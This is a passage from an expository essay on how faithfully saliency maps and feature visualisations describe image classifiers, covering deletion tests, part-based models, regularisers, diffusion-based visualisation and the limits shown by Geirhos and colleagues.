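
The image results are less damaging than they sound, because they concern single pixels and most viewers care about regions. But they don't support the hope that training removes the problem.

Some questions can still be answered. Most attribution methods describe a linear network correctly, and the gradient is reliable for extremely small changes to the input. A user with a specific question can also test the network directly by changing the input and looking at the output.

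Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many trials it takes to test directly for the effect of a watermark on an X-ray. In their example, the user wants to know whether changing the watermark's pixels by 5 percent can change the output by more than 1 percent, and the network's output never changes faster than its input. For a single pixel, their formula gives a better than 90 percent chance of detecting such an effect after five trials, with no false alarms. Ten pixels require roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

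### Deleting the marked pixels

Researchers often compare saliency methods with the deletion test, a direct test that needs less computation. As in the blurring experiment that favoured guided backpropagation, a program replaces the pixels with the highest attributions first and records how quickly the score falls. Researchers usually report the area under the score curve, so lower is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores those pixels first, so higher is better.

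The test can't distinguish between the three maps of the multiplication, because the score changes in the same way whichever white pixel the program replaces first. Replacing one with a value *v* changes the score to *v*, and replacing both changes it to *v*².

In other cases the order matters, but the best order depends on what replaces the pixels. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. Blacking out x₁ changes the score by 0.3 and blacking out x₂ changes it by 0.9, so x₂ looks more important. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the score by 1.5 on average at x₁ and by 0.5 at x₂, so x₁ looks more important. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for linear models. Replacing pixels with zero makes integrated gradients and gradient × image optimal, while adding uniform noise makes the plain gradient optimal, so the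 test favours maps that share its baseline.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had already found this kind of instability in practice. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. Gradient × image ranked first when they replaced pixels with the average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours.

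Deleting the least important pixels first, which should keep the score high for as long as possible, reversed the ranking of the methods and put the edge detector among the best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector does well because it gives low values to large areas of flat colour, which can be painted over with little loss of information. Painting over an edge with a single colour, however, changes its contrast but leaves the edge in place.

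The rankings also varied from photograph to photograph. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every photograph gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree only as much as expected by chance. The highest value they found was 0.48, below a common reliability threshold of 0.65. A method with a good average score may therefore still produce a poor map for a particular photograph.

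Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with more than 15 methods and 11 ways of replacing pixels. Deletion rankings again changed with the replacement. Insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images unlike anything the network had seen in training.

They also found a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image natural. Filling the gap with a realistic background avoids strange images but can put back what the test was meant to remove. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, an image generator will replace the snow with more snow. Their solution was to fill the gap with an image synthesised to bring the network's last internal layer as close to zero as possible. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

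*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how the choice of replacement affects the results. It tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or no lesion. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between them. This allows a cleaner form of deletion, attention masking, which removes a patch from the calculation instead of painting over it.

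The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and for three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout traces attention through the layers and weights it by gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
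| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the test barely distinguished the best maps from a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The "black" value was far outside the range of any test scan, so the network was probably responding more to the patches' unusual values than to the loss of information. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random.

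Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout still took the top two places with all four replacements. Their order changed with the replacement, but the differences between them were small compared with the uncertainty. Grad-CAM did better on the insertion test, and Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30 percent of the deletions. A deletion test with a suitable replacement can apparently identify poor maps, but it is a poor way to choose the best of the good ones.

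Some of Grad-CAM's advantage also came from being given the class to explain. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. The study is also limited by its use of a single network, which classified only 57 percent of the test scans correctly.

### Networks that use only what they mark

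Engineers can build a network whose explanation is part of its calculation, instead of looking for a better map of an existing network. Several image classifiers already divide a picture into parts and report how much each part contributed. But attention mixes information from the whole picture, so the evidence credited to a bird's wing may come from its head or the background.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this leakage on photographs of 200 kinds of bird. When they restricted five existing part-based classifiers to processing each part from its own pixels, accuracy fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. When they painted over a part, the classifiers still assigned it most of its original evidence.

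Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, prevents the leakage by design. It divides the object into up to six parts and processes each one separately. It then processes the parts in pairs, so that it can still use evidence that depends on two parts together. The score for a class is exactly

score = sum of the part terms + sum of the pair terms

and each term depends only on the pixels of the part or pair that gets the credit.

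The pair terms can avoid the multiplication problem. A model with these terms can give the whole score of 1 to the pair, so nobody has to decide how to split it between x₁ and x₂. A picture then has to show the link between two regions as well as the brightness of each, so Tomczyk and colleagues draw lines between the parts.

An exact sum doesn't guarantee that the terms predict anything, so they also removed parts from 200 test images and compared the effects with the contributions the model had assigned to those parts. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.34 for the best rival model. In another test, they replaced a part with the same part from a different class of object. On the datasets with closely related classes, the new part's term pointed to the class it came from in 57 to 80 percent of cases, and almost never to the original class.

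The separation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on the three datasets where they compared it with the same model using full attention. On the bird dataset, accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.9 percent.

The guarantee applies to whole parts, so it doesn't show which pixels within a wing mattered. The model isolates each part's evidence, but it chooses the boundaries between parts using features of the wider image. The removal test also depends on what fills the gap. A removed part kept 5.9 percent of its evidence when the average colour replaced it, and 18.8 percent when a blurred copy did. IsoPartFormer explains only its own decisions, so a hospital that already uses another classifier would have to replace that classifier to benefit.

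### Labels that define the quantity

For most networks, then, the person who publishes a saliency map has to say what it measures. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, separates methods that describe the effect of changing a pixel from methods that divide the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction among the pixels. Viewers can't tell the two kinds apart by looking. The first two maps of the multiplication look identical after rescaling, although one shows the effect of a small change and the other shows shares of the score.

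Chaszczewicz (2023) argues in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that no saliency method is a reliable explanation for every purpose, and that even a perfect metric would not settle whether people draw useful conclusions from the picture. This is a good reason to state the question first. A caption for the second map could read "Each pixel's share of the rise in score from an all-black image (0) to this image (1), by integrated gradients". The caption for the third map would keep the method but change the baseline to "an image in which only the first pixel is white". If the caption also reports a deletion score, it should state what replaced the deleted pixels.

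The labels Tufte's rule calls for mostly identify a known quantity, such as miles per gallon. His closest example to a baseline is the base year of an inflation-adjusted chart. Changing the base year from 1967 to 1977 multiplies every figure by the same number, so the bars keep their proportions and a reader who overlooks the label still sees the right shape. But changing the multiplication's baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the proportions from equal shares to all or nothing, so a reader who overlooks that label can't tell what the picture shows.

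## How much of a feature visualisation comes from the network

A caption can state which quantity a saliency map shows, but a feature visualisation is harder to caption because the search that produces it needs extra rules to make the image legible. What a viewer sees therefore depends on both the network and those rules.

### Climbing from noise

Researchers call the search activation maximisation. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write its goal as

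x* = arg maxₓ (aᵢ(x) − R(x))

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit *i* for the image x, and R is the regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. In practice, the program starts from noise and alternates between a small step along the gradient and a regularising operation, such as a slight blur. One round of this is

x ← r(x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x)

where η is the step size and r is the regularising operation. This version is more flexible than the penalty, because some useful operations don't correspond to any formula for R.

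A two-pixel image is enough to show how the network and the method's settings together produce a feature visualisation. The unit in this example detects a vertical edge, so its activation is the left pixel's value minus the right's. The penalty is λ times the square of that difference, which discourages contrast between neighbours. Both pixels start at the same grey and must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

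| Starting grey | λ | Final left pixel | Final right pixel | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The unit always makes the left pixel end up brighter. When there is a penalty, λ sets the contrast. Neither the activation nor the penalty depends on the average brightness, so it stays at the level of the starting grey. The left pixel's value of 0.65 depends on the unit, the penalty and the starting image together, so the pixel can't be classified as either data or decoration.

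### Why the raw image looks like noise

Without a regulariser, the image from a real network fills with fine patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects in ordinary photographs tends to appear too, but the fine patterns still dominate.

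Part of the noise comes from how networks shrink an image. Some layers skip positions or merge small blocks of values, and both operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger weights on fine edge detectors also contribute. In their experiments, the five coarsest edge detectors in the first layer had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest, so later layers may need larger weights on the fine detectors to use them. The gradient is multiplied by the same weights on its way back to the pixels, which would emphasise fine detail.

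Both explanations trace the noise to the network, so by Tufte's standard the noise is data. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, argue that it isn't very interesting data, because people use these networks on natural images and so have comparatively little reason to study how they behave on anything else. That seems right for someone studying how a classifier handles photographs of dogs, but not how an attacker could fool it.

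Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, question whether the gradient is the right direction to follow. At many neurons, the gradient passes through either fully or not at all, depending on the sign of the neuron's summed input. They replace this switch with a gradual one, but only when computing the gradient, so the network's predictions don't change. Ten steps in the new direction added recognisable ostrich necks, eyes and beaks to ordinary photographs that contained no ostrich. In a matched comparison on other classes, the plain gradient produced mostly noise.

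This is good evidence that a legible result doesn't always need an explicit image prior. But the search began with a photograph, which already has natural colours and smooth areas, and the altered backward pass is a design choice. Guided backpropagation also alters the backward pass, and its crisp maps hardly depend on the class, though the ostrich pictures do change with the class. Satkiewicz and colleagues also found that their method reduced infidelity, a measure of how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input, to between about a fifth and a third of its value for plain gradient ascent.

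### What the regularisers do

*Feature Visualization* arranges the usual methods by how strongly they regularise the image, from no regularisation to picking real photographs that excite the unit. Weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but shows the viewer less about how the network behaves in real use, while strong regularisation gives "more realistic examples at risk of misleading correlations".

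Frequency penalties reduce noise directly, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at each step. They also weaken genuine edges, because edges are fine detail too.

Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each optimisation step. A pattern that excites the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place stops working, so it is filtered out. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's visualisations of a "tree frog" unit, random shifts produce larger and crisper structures than optimising without them.

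Learned priors go further by using a second model, trained on real images, to restrict the search to pictures that look realistic. *Feature Visualization* says this approach gives the most photorealistic results, but warns that viewers may be unable to tell what came from the network being visualised and what came from the prior.

With a change of basis, the program adjusts waves of brightness and colour across the whole image, rather than separate pixels. It scales the waves so that fine ones don't get an advantage, and mixes the colours so that they vary independently. This doesn't change which image would score highest, but it can change which of many high-scoring images the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The new basis does seem to reduce the noise when every other regulariser is turned off.

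Most of the images in that article combine several of these methods. They took 2,560 steps each, and before every step the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the mixture into a formula. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

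exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

The right-hand factor is an assumption about which images are likely, made before anyone examines the network. For instance, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels assumes that smooth images are more likely.

### One gorilla, four settings

Yosinski and colleagues published a direct comparison. They visualised the output unit for "gorilla" with four combinations of regularisers, and nine images for each.

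| Blur | Other operations | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Width 0.5, every 4 steps | Blanks the faintest 50 percent of pixels | A sparse set of important regions |
| None | Shrinks all values by 30 percent at each step, blanks the faintest 20 percent | Fine patterns |
| Width 1, every 4 steps | Shrinks all values by 0.01 percent at each step | Coarse patterns |
| Width 0.5, every 4 steps | Blanks the 90 percent of pixels that contribute least to the activation | Sparse, since few pixels survive |

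The unit is the same throughout, so the differences in style come from the settings. A viewer who saw only the third version might conclude that the unit responds to soft, coarse shapes, when the softness comes from the blur. The blank areas in the first and last versions come from the blanking, so they don't show that the unit ignores backgrounds. Without it, the background would also have filled with patterns that raise the activation a little, because the gradient is generally non-zero at every pixel.

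Whatever makes the image look like a gorilla in all four versions is much more likely to come from the unit, because none of the operations contains information about apes and blurring can't create a face. Yosinski and colleagues make a similar point about their beetles, which have structure spanning more than 100 pixels even though the regularisers are simple. They take this as a sign that the network has learned something about how distant parts of an object fit together.

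Human selection also shaped the gorilla visualisation, though it appears in no formula. The researchers looked at results from 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other. For each of the other classes, they selected four interpretable images. This selection acted as a further regulariser that favoured pictures people recognise.

### Erasing what is not data

Tufte advises designers to erase ink that carries no data, within reason. This works for a bar chart because removing the grid lines leaves the bars unchanged. Nobody can remove a regulariser's effect from a finished feature visualisation this way, because it influenced every step of the optimisation and each step built on the one before. Running the optimisation again without the regulariser produces a different image, usually a noisy one.

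Blanking the pixels that contribute least to the activation is the closest equivalent to Tufte's eraser, but the blur has already shaped the pixels that remain. In the two-pixel example, both pixels affect the activation, and the penalty has altered both.

Taken literally, the data-ink ratio would also favour the unregularised image, because it follows the network's gradient most closely. Yet most viewers can learn almost nothing from that image. Regularisation makes it legible by adding content that doesn't come from the network.

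Chartjunk fits slightly better, at least for DeepDream, a variant of the method that Google researchers popularised in 2015. DeepDream changes the image to increase the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer, rather than the activation of a chosen unit. The gradient of a² is 2a, so a neuron with an activation of 3 gets three times the weight of a neuron with an activation of 1. This exaggerates whatever the layer already detects in a photograph, however faintly.

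Mahendran and Vedaldi credit this work with showing which structures different layers capture and that networks can generate aesthetically pleasing images. The public mostly used it to make such images. An animal emerging from a cloud does reflect something the network learned, but a person who hangs the picture on a wall is using it as decoration and doesn't need to know which units produced it.

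Decoration isn't always harmful in charts. Scott Bateman and colleagues (2010), in *Useful Junk?*, compared plain charts with versions built into elaborate illustrations. People described both kinds equally accurately, and after two to three weeks they remembered the illustrated charts better. The charts had known values, so the researchers could check whether the illustrations had misled anyone. Regularisers also make a picture easier to take in and remember, but a feature visualisation has no known values to check viewers' descriptions against. If the regulariser adds a striking shape, viewers may remember the shape and attribute it to the network.

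### Fixing the strength of every wave

The methods in *Feature Visualization* work less well on newer and larger networks, where fine noise gets through despite the transformations. In 2023, Fel, Boissin and colleagues, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, proposed a stricter rule, which they call MACO. Any image is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large collection of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

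φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

Here r stands for the fixed magnitudes and φ for the phases. F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image, τ applies a random crop and some noise, and E is the average over these random changes. The method varies phase because, in experiments, people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude.

The magnitudes are a weak prior. They are the same for every class, so they can't determine whether a picture shows a shark or a dog, but they can fill it with patterns that the unit ignores. Suppose a row of pixels is made of two waves, a coarse one with a fixed magnitude of 4 and a fine one with a magnitude of 1, and the unit responds only to the fine wave. The search moves the fine wave's crests to the position that activates the unit most and leaves the coarse wave wherever the starting noise put it. Variation in brightness grows with the square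 of the magnitude, so 16/17 of the variation, or 94 percent, comes from the coarse wave, which doesn't affect the unit.

The data-ink ratio in this small example works out to 6 percent. A real network combines the waves in ways that don't allow them to be separated so neatly, but running the search again from different noise is still a practical check. In the small example, the coarse wave would move while the fine one stayed in place.

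Fel and colleagues measured realism and activation on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They removed parts one after another from MACO and from the older method, which searches over waves without fixing their magnitudes. "Distance" measures how far an image is from real photographs of its class in the network's representation. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values mean more realistic images on both measures. The last column is the class score.

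| Version | Distance | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680 | 299 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Older method | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
| Older method without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Within each method, removing the transformations more than doubles the activation score and makes the images less realistic, so a realistic image is usually not the one that activates the unit most. But greater realism doesn't always reduce activation, since the full version of MACO beats the full version of the older method on all three measures.

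The transparency mask in the table is meant to show which parts of the picture matter. It hides regions where the gradient stayed small during the search, but it can't separate the network's contribution to a pixel from the prior's.

Fel and colleagues caution that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well. A visualisation may have to depart from natural magnitudes to reveal a spurious feature, and it would then score worse on their measures.

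### Realism from photographs and image generators

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising activations. The method collects real photographs of a class, or image patches that excite an inner unit, and records how strongly the channels in several layers respond. It then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. If a channel's values are 0, 1 and 5 for the photographs, an image that gives 5, 5 and 5 doesn't match, so repeating the same eye or ear all over the picture doesn't improve the match.

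ResNet50, the network under study, assigned 99.9 percent of VITAL's images to the intended class, but only 29.4 percent of MACO's and 21.3 percent of the older method's, even though both are designed to raise that class's score. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 66.6 percent of VITAL's images and 69.1 percent of real photographs.

These results show that the images are recognisable, but that outcome is partly built into the method, because an image whose activations resemble those of real goldfish will probably get the label "goldfish". The images do reflect what the network extracts from the photographs, since the photographs pass through it first. But they are unlikely to reveal a strange stimulus that the photographs don't contain, which activation maximisation is better at doing.

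The results for MACO also vary a lot between studies. Fel and colleagues reported that VGG16 recognised 90 percent of the MACO images made for ResNetV2, a different network. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50 recognised fewer than a third of the MACO images made for it. The studies used different networks and image sizes, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a single success rate for MACO would mean little.

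Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, bring much stronger priors. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of pixels. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, makes an image from the completed sentence. The classifier scores the image, and *DEXTER* uses the gradient of that score, passed back through the generator, to adjust the choice of words.

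The paper includes an excellent comparison in which the generator is prompted with the class name alone. This shows how much the generator can do without the network under study. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100 per class, that activated the target class.

| Prompt | 15 classes recognised by the object | 15 classes recognised by context | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
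| DEXTER's words | 87.9 | 63.0 | 75.4 |

The search added almost nothing for classes that the network recognises by the object itself, but it added about 20 images per 100 for classes where the network relies heavily on context, such as the surroundings of a dog sled. The exact gains are uncertain because each group had only 15 classes, with large differences between classes. Still, the network seems to contribute mostly where its behaviour departs from the ordinary meaning of the class name.

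DEXTER is also unusual because a viewer can identify what the search selected: six words from the language model's vocabulary of 30,522. Those words carry at most about 90 bits of information, enough to set 90 pixels to black or white. Stable Diffusion generates the rest of the picture. Applying Tufte's principle of erasing non-data ink would remove the picture and leave the words.

The words DEXTER returns can be informative. One classifier of land birds and water birds was trained on photographs in which most birds were in their usual habitat. DEXTER returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for one class and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the other, none of which names a bird. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to sort the training images into groups and retrained the classifier with attention to the weakest group. Accuracy on that group was 90.5 percent, compared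 with 62.6 percent after ordinary training.

The image-quality scores are much weaker evidence about the network, because Stable Diffusion can draw a good photo with or without a classifier. The measure compares each picture with the phrases "Good photo" and "Bad photo". DEXTER scores 0.94, and the 2015 method of Yosinski and colleagues scores 0.37.

Zhou and colleagues object that many internal features have no good description in words. Their own method, EnergyDPS, leaves out the prompt and lets the unit's activation guide the diffusion model directly. It draws images from

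q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x))

where p(x) is the diffusion model's estimate of how common an image is and β sets the strength of the guidance. When β is 0, the network has no influence and the picture is pure prior.

This formula can also hide some of what activates a unit. *Feature Visualization* describes a GoogLeNet unit that responds to dog fur and also to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. If both produced exactly the same activation, and dogs were 99 times as common as such spoons in photographs, 99 percent of the samples would show dogs, whatever the value of β. The samples would fairly represent what usually activates the unit in photographs, but they would be a poor guide to the full range of things that can activate it.

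Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision network, and tuned three methods to reach similar activations. Four people then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept.

| Method | Average activation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer, which also searches for prompts | 15.3 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 2.92 |

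The EnergyDPS pictures were clearer, but not because they activated the features more strongly. Many different images can produce an activation of about 16, and the prior strongly influences which one the viewer sees. In another experiment, the subject of the picture changed as the image was pulled increasingly strongly towards a fixed text prompt, even though the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7.

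In neuroscience, too, more realistic images do not always produce higher predicted activation. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) generated images meant to excite seven regions of the human brain. Their images were more realistic than those of an earlier method for all seven regions, as measured by FID, but the predicted rise in activity was smaller for three regions and equal for one.

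A stronger regulariser can sometimes make a visualisation show more of what the network has learned. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) visualises features inside Stable Diffusion. One feature first gave a muddy texture. With stronger transformations and a penalty on unusual values, it gave a clean, cable-like shape, which matched the training images that activated the feature. The regulariser had apparently helped the search escape a poor solution. Without those training images, a viewer couldn't rule out that the regulariser had only made the image tidier.

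In an opposite example from the same study, the search started from a picture generated by amplifying the chosen feature. The feature usually produced human figures, but one setting gave plain images that resembled the starting picture. Their activation was only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best setting. Without the activation value, a viewer could easily mistake a plain image for a finding about the feature.

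### What an honest display would print

A figure by Yosinski and colleagues already provides part of an honest display. It has a row for each regulariser, with its strength increasing from none at the left to very strong at the right. These are small multiples in Tufte's sense, and they let a viewer see which features of the image appear only with blur. Each setting should also have images from several different starting points, to show which details are left over from the starting noise. For a method with an image generator, the row should begin with the image the generator produces when the network has no influence.

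Every image needs its activation printed underneath, along with the range for ordinary inputs. One feature in Szokalski and Modrzejewski's study reached 14.3 in a visualisation, while its normal range was 3 to 5. The picture mixed fur with fragments of animals, and readers can tell from these numbers that it shows a response far beyond anything in normal use. The caption should also include how many settings the researchers tried and how they chose among them. Szokalski and Modrzejewski, for instance, ran each search with and without a certain kind of noise and reported the better result.

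The display should also include real photographs, ranging from weakly to strongly activating. For example, the ordinary visualisation of the GoogLeNet unit that responds to fur has two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When *Feature Visualization* added a term that pushes several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. Real photographs, including the spoon, broadly confirmed this. This check was necessary because the added term can itself make unrelated eyes appear.

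The most strongly activating photographs aren't enough to show everything a channel responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel that responds most to dog faces but also to flowers. None of its top nine training images contained a flower, but the synthesised images partly showed flowers. Photographs that activated the channel less strongly might also have revealed its response to flowers.

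All this takes more space than a single striking image, but not much more computing. Görgün and colleagues report that MACO needs 23 to 28 seconds per image, so a row of twelve would take about five minutes.

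## Whether a feature visualisation describes the response to real images

Even if a search found the image that activates a unit most, with no regulariser shaping the result, the image would show only the highest point of the unit's response curve. Tufte's rule against showing data out of context applies because people usually want to know how a unit responds to photographs, and most photographs may be far from that point.

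### A grey square for a noise detector

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell an example by the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár in which a unit detects random noise, but the image that activates it most is a plain grey square.

Suppose a program makes noise images by starting from mid-grey and adding a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution, to every colour value. The unit measures how probable an image is under this process. Apart from constants, the logarithm of that probability is

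a(x) = −½ Σᵢ zᵢ²

where zᵢ is the difference between colour value *i* and grey, in standard deviations. Any difference lowers the score, so the maximum is 0, for an image that is grey everywhere.

Typical noise images are far from this maximum. Each colour value differs from grey by about one standard deviation, and an image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. By Pythagoras' theorem, the image's distance from grey is √150,528, or about 388 standard deviations, and its score is about −75,264. Almost all noise images lie between 385 and 391 standard deviations from grey, so in practice the program will never produce one that looks like the visualisation.

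This is hard to picture because familiar examples have only one or two dimensions. With a single colour value, about two-thirds of random draws fall within one standard deviation of the peak. With many values, Leavitt and Morcos explain, the distribution resembles a soap bubble, with nearly all the draws in a thin shell and the peak at the empty centre.

A regulariser wouldn't help, since blurring the image or penalising contrast would also push the search towards grey. A gallery of noise images wouldn't fully describe the unit either. Its score depends only on the distance from grey, so a photograph at the same distance gets the same score as the noise. Someone would discover this only by testing the unit on images chosen for the purpose.

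### Do photographs take the same path?

Huszár's unit is invented, and trained networks might not behave this way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, therefore devised a check for real networks and ran it on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same neurons as photographs of cats do as it passes through the network. The researchers visualised output units because it is clear which class each is supposed to detect.

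For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. They did this for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a visualisation with a photograph of its class. If the average correlations are *s*, *d* and *v* respectively, the normalised similarity is

(*v* − *d*) ÷ (*s* − *d*)

A similarity of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For instance, if the correlation is 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes and 0.21 between the visualisation and photographs of its class, the similarity is 0.1.

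In about the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0. A cat visualisation resembled photographs of cats there about as little as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas do. The similarity rose in the last third, but this doesn't prove that the two kinds of image took the same path through the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The experiment covered ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualisations each, because comparing all the photographs would have taken about 1,800 years.

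A feature visualisation can misrepresent a unit's response to real images when several different features can strongly activate the unit. Suppose a "dog" unit adds the output of a fur detector to ten times the output of a detector for some fine pattern. If the pattern rarely occurs in photographs, fur accounts for nearly all of the unit's activity on them. An unconstrained search for an image that maximises the unit's activation will mostly produce the pattern. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes.

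A reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed the check only because they are unlike the training images. The researchers repeated the two photograph comparisons with other datasets, including one that contains none of the network's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets still resembled one another much more than the visualisations resembled photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result. However, both photographs in each pair came from the same unfamiliar dataset. A stricter control would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats, which look very different from the photographs but are still easy for people to recognise.

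The check also compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each place in the image. A visualisation with ears scattered around its edges could activate the same channels as a photograph but in different places, and the correlation would be low. Photographs of a class also vary in layout, but they tend to have some things in common, such as an upright animal near the middle. Averaging each channel over all positions would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout.

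Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, but their evidence supports this only for one visualisation method applied to the output units of one network. Feature visualisation might work better for units in early layers. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who treats a class visualisation as a summary of how the network recognises that class.

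A visualisation can pass the check and still mislead. In an example from the same paper, all the cows in the training data stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would activate the network much as the photographs do, but it would suggest that the unit detects cows.

The VITAL method of Görgün and colleagues comes close to a direct answer by optimising images to match the distribution of activations in real photographs. For inner units, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit being visualised. Grass may activate many channels in photographs of birds, for example, but it should contribute little to the picture of a unit that detects beaks. VITAL's images would probably do better on the path check, particularly in a version that ignored position. That result would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the method optimises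 something close to what the check measures.

### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Geirhos and colleagues prove that even a perfect search would not guarantee that a user can predict a unit's activation for some other image. They assume that the user knows exactly which images give the unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those two activations are.

Always guessing the midpoint between the two extremes keeps the error within half the range. The theorem states that, for many kinds of function, no rule based on the two extremes can guarantee a tighter bound.

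Two units with a single pixel as input show why. Both have an activation of 0 when the pixel is black (0) and 1 when it is white (1):

- Unit A computes 2 × max(0, x − 0.5), so it stays at 0 until the pixel is mid-grey and then rises steadily to 1.
- Unit B computes 1 − 2 × max(0, 0.5 − x), so it rises steadily to 1 at mid-grey and then stays there.

A feature visualisation of either unit could be a white pixel, and the image that activates it least could be a black one. But at mid-grey, A's activation is 0 and B's is 1. Whatever number the user predicts for mid-grey will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The user can't even tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. (Black and white are tied with other shades in the flat stretches, but giving those stretches a very slight slope would break the ties and hardly change the gap.)

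Each unit needs only one neuron, of the common kind that replaces negative values with zero. Training doesn't rule out either unit, because each fits some set of training data as well as any function could.

The table shows what a user can reliably predict from the two extremes, depending on what else the user knows about the function.

| Known about the function | Can the user predict its value, even roughly? | Can the user tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
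|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to the lowest possible error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
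| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

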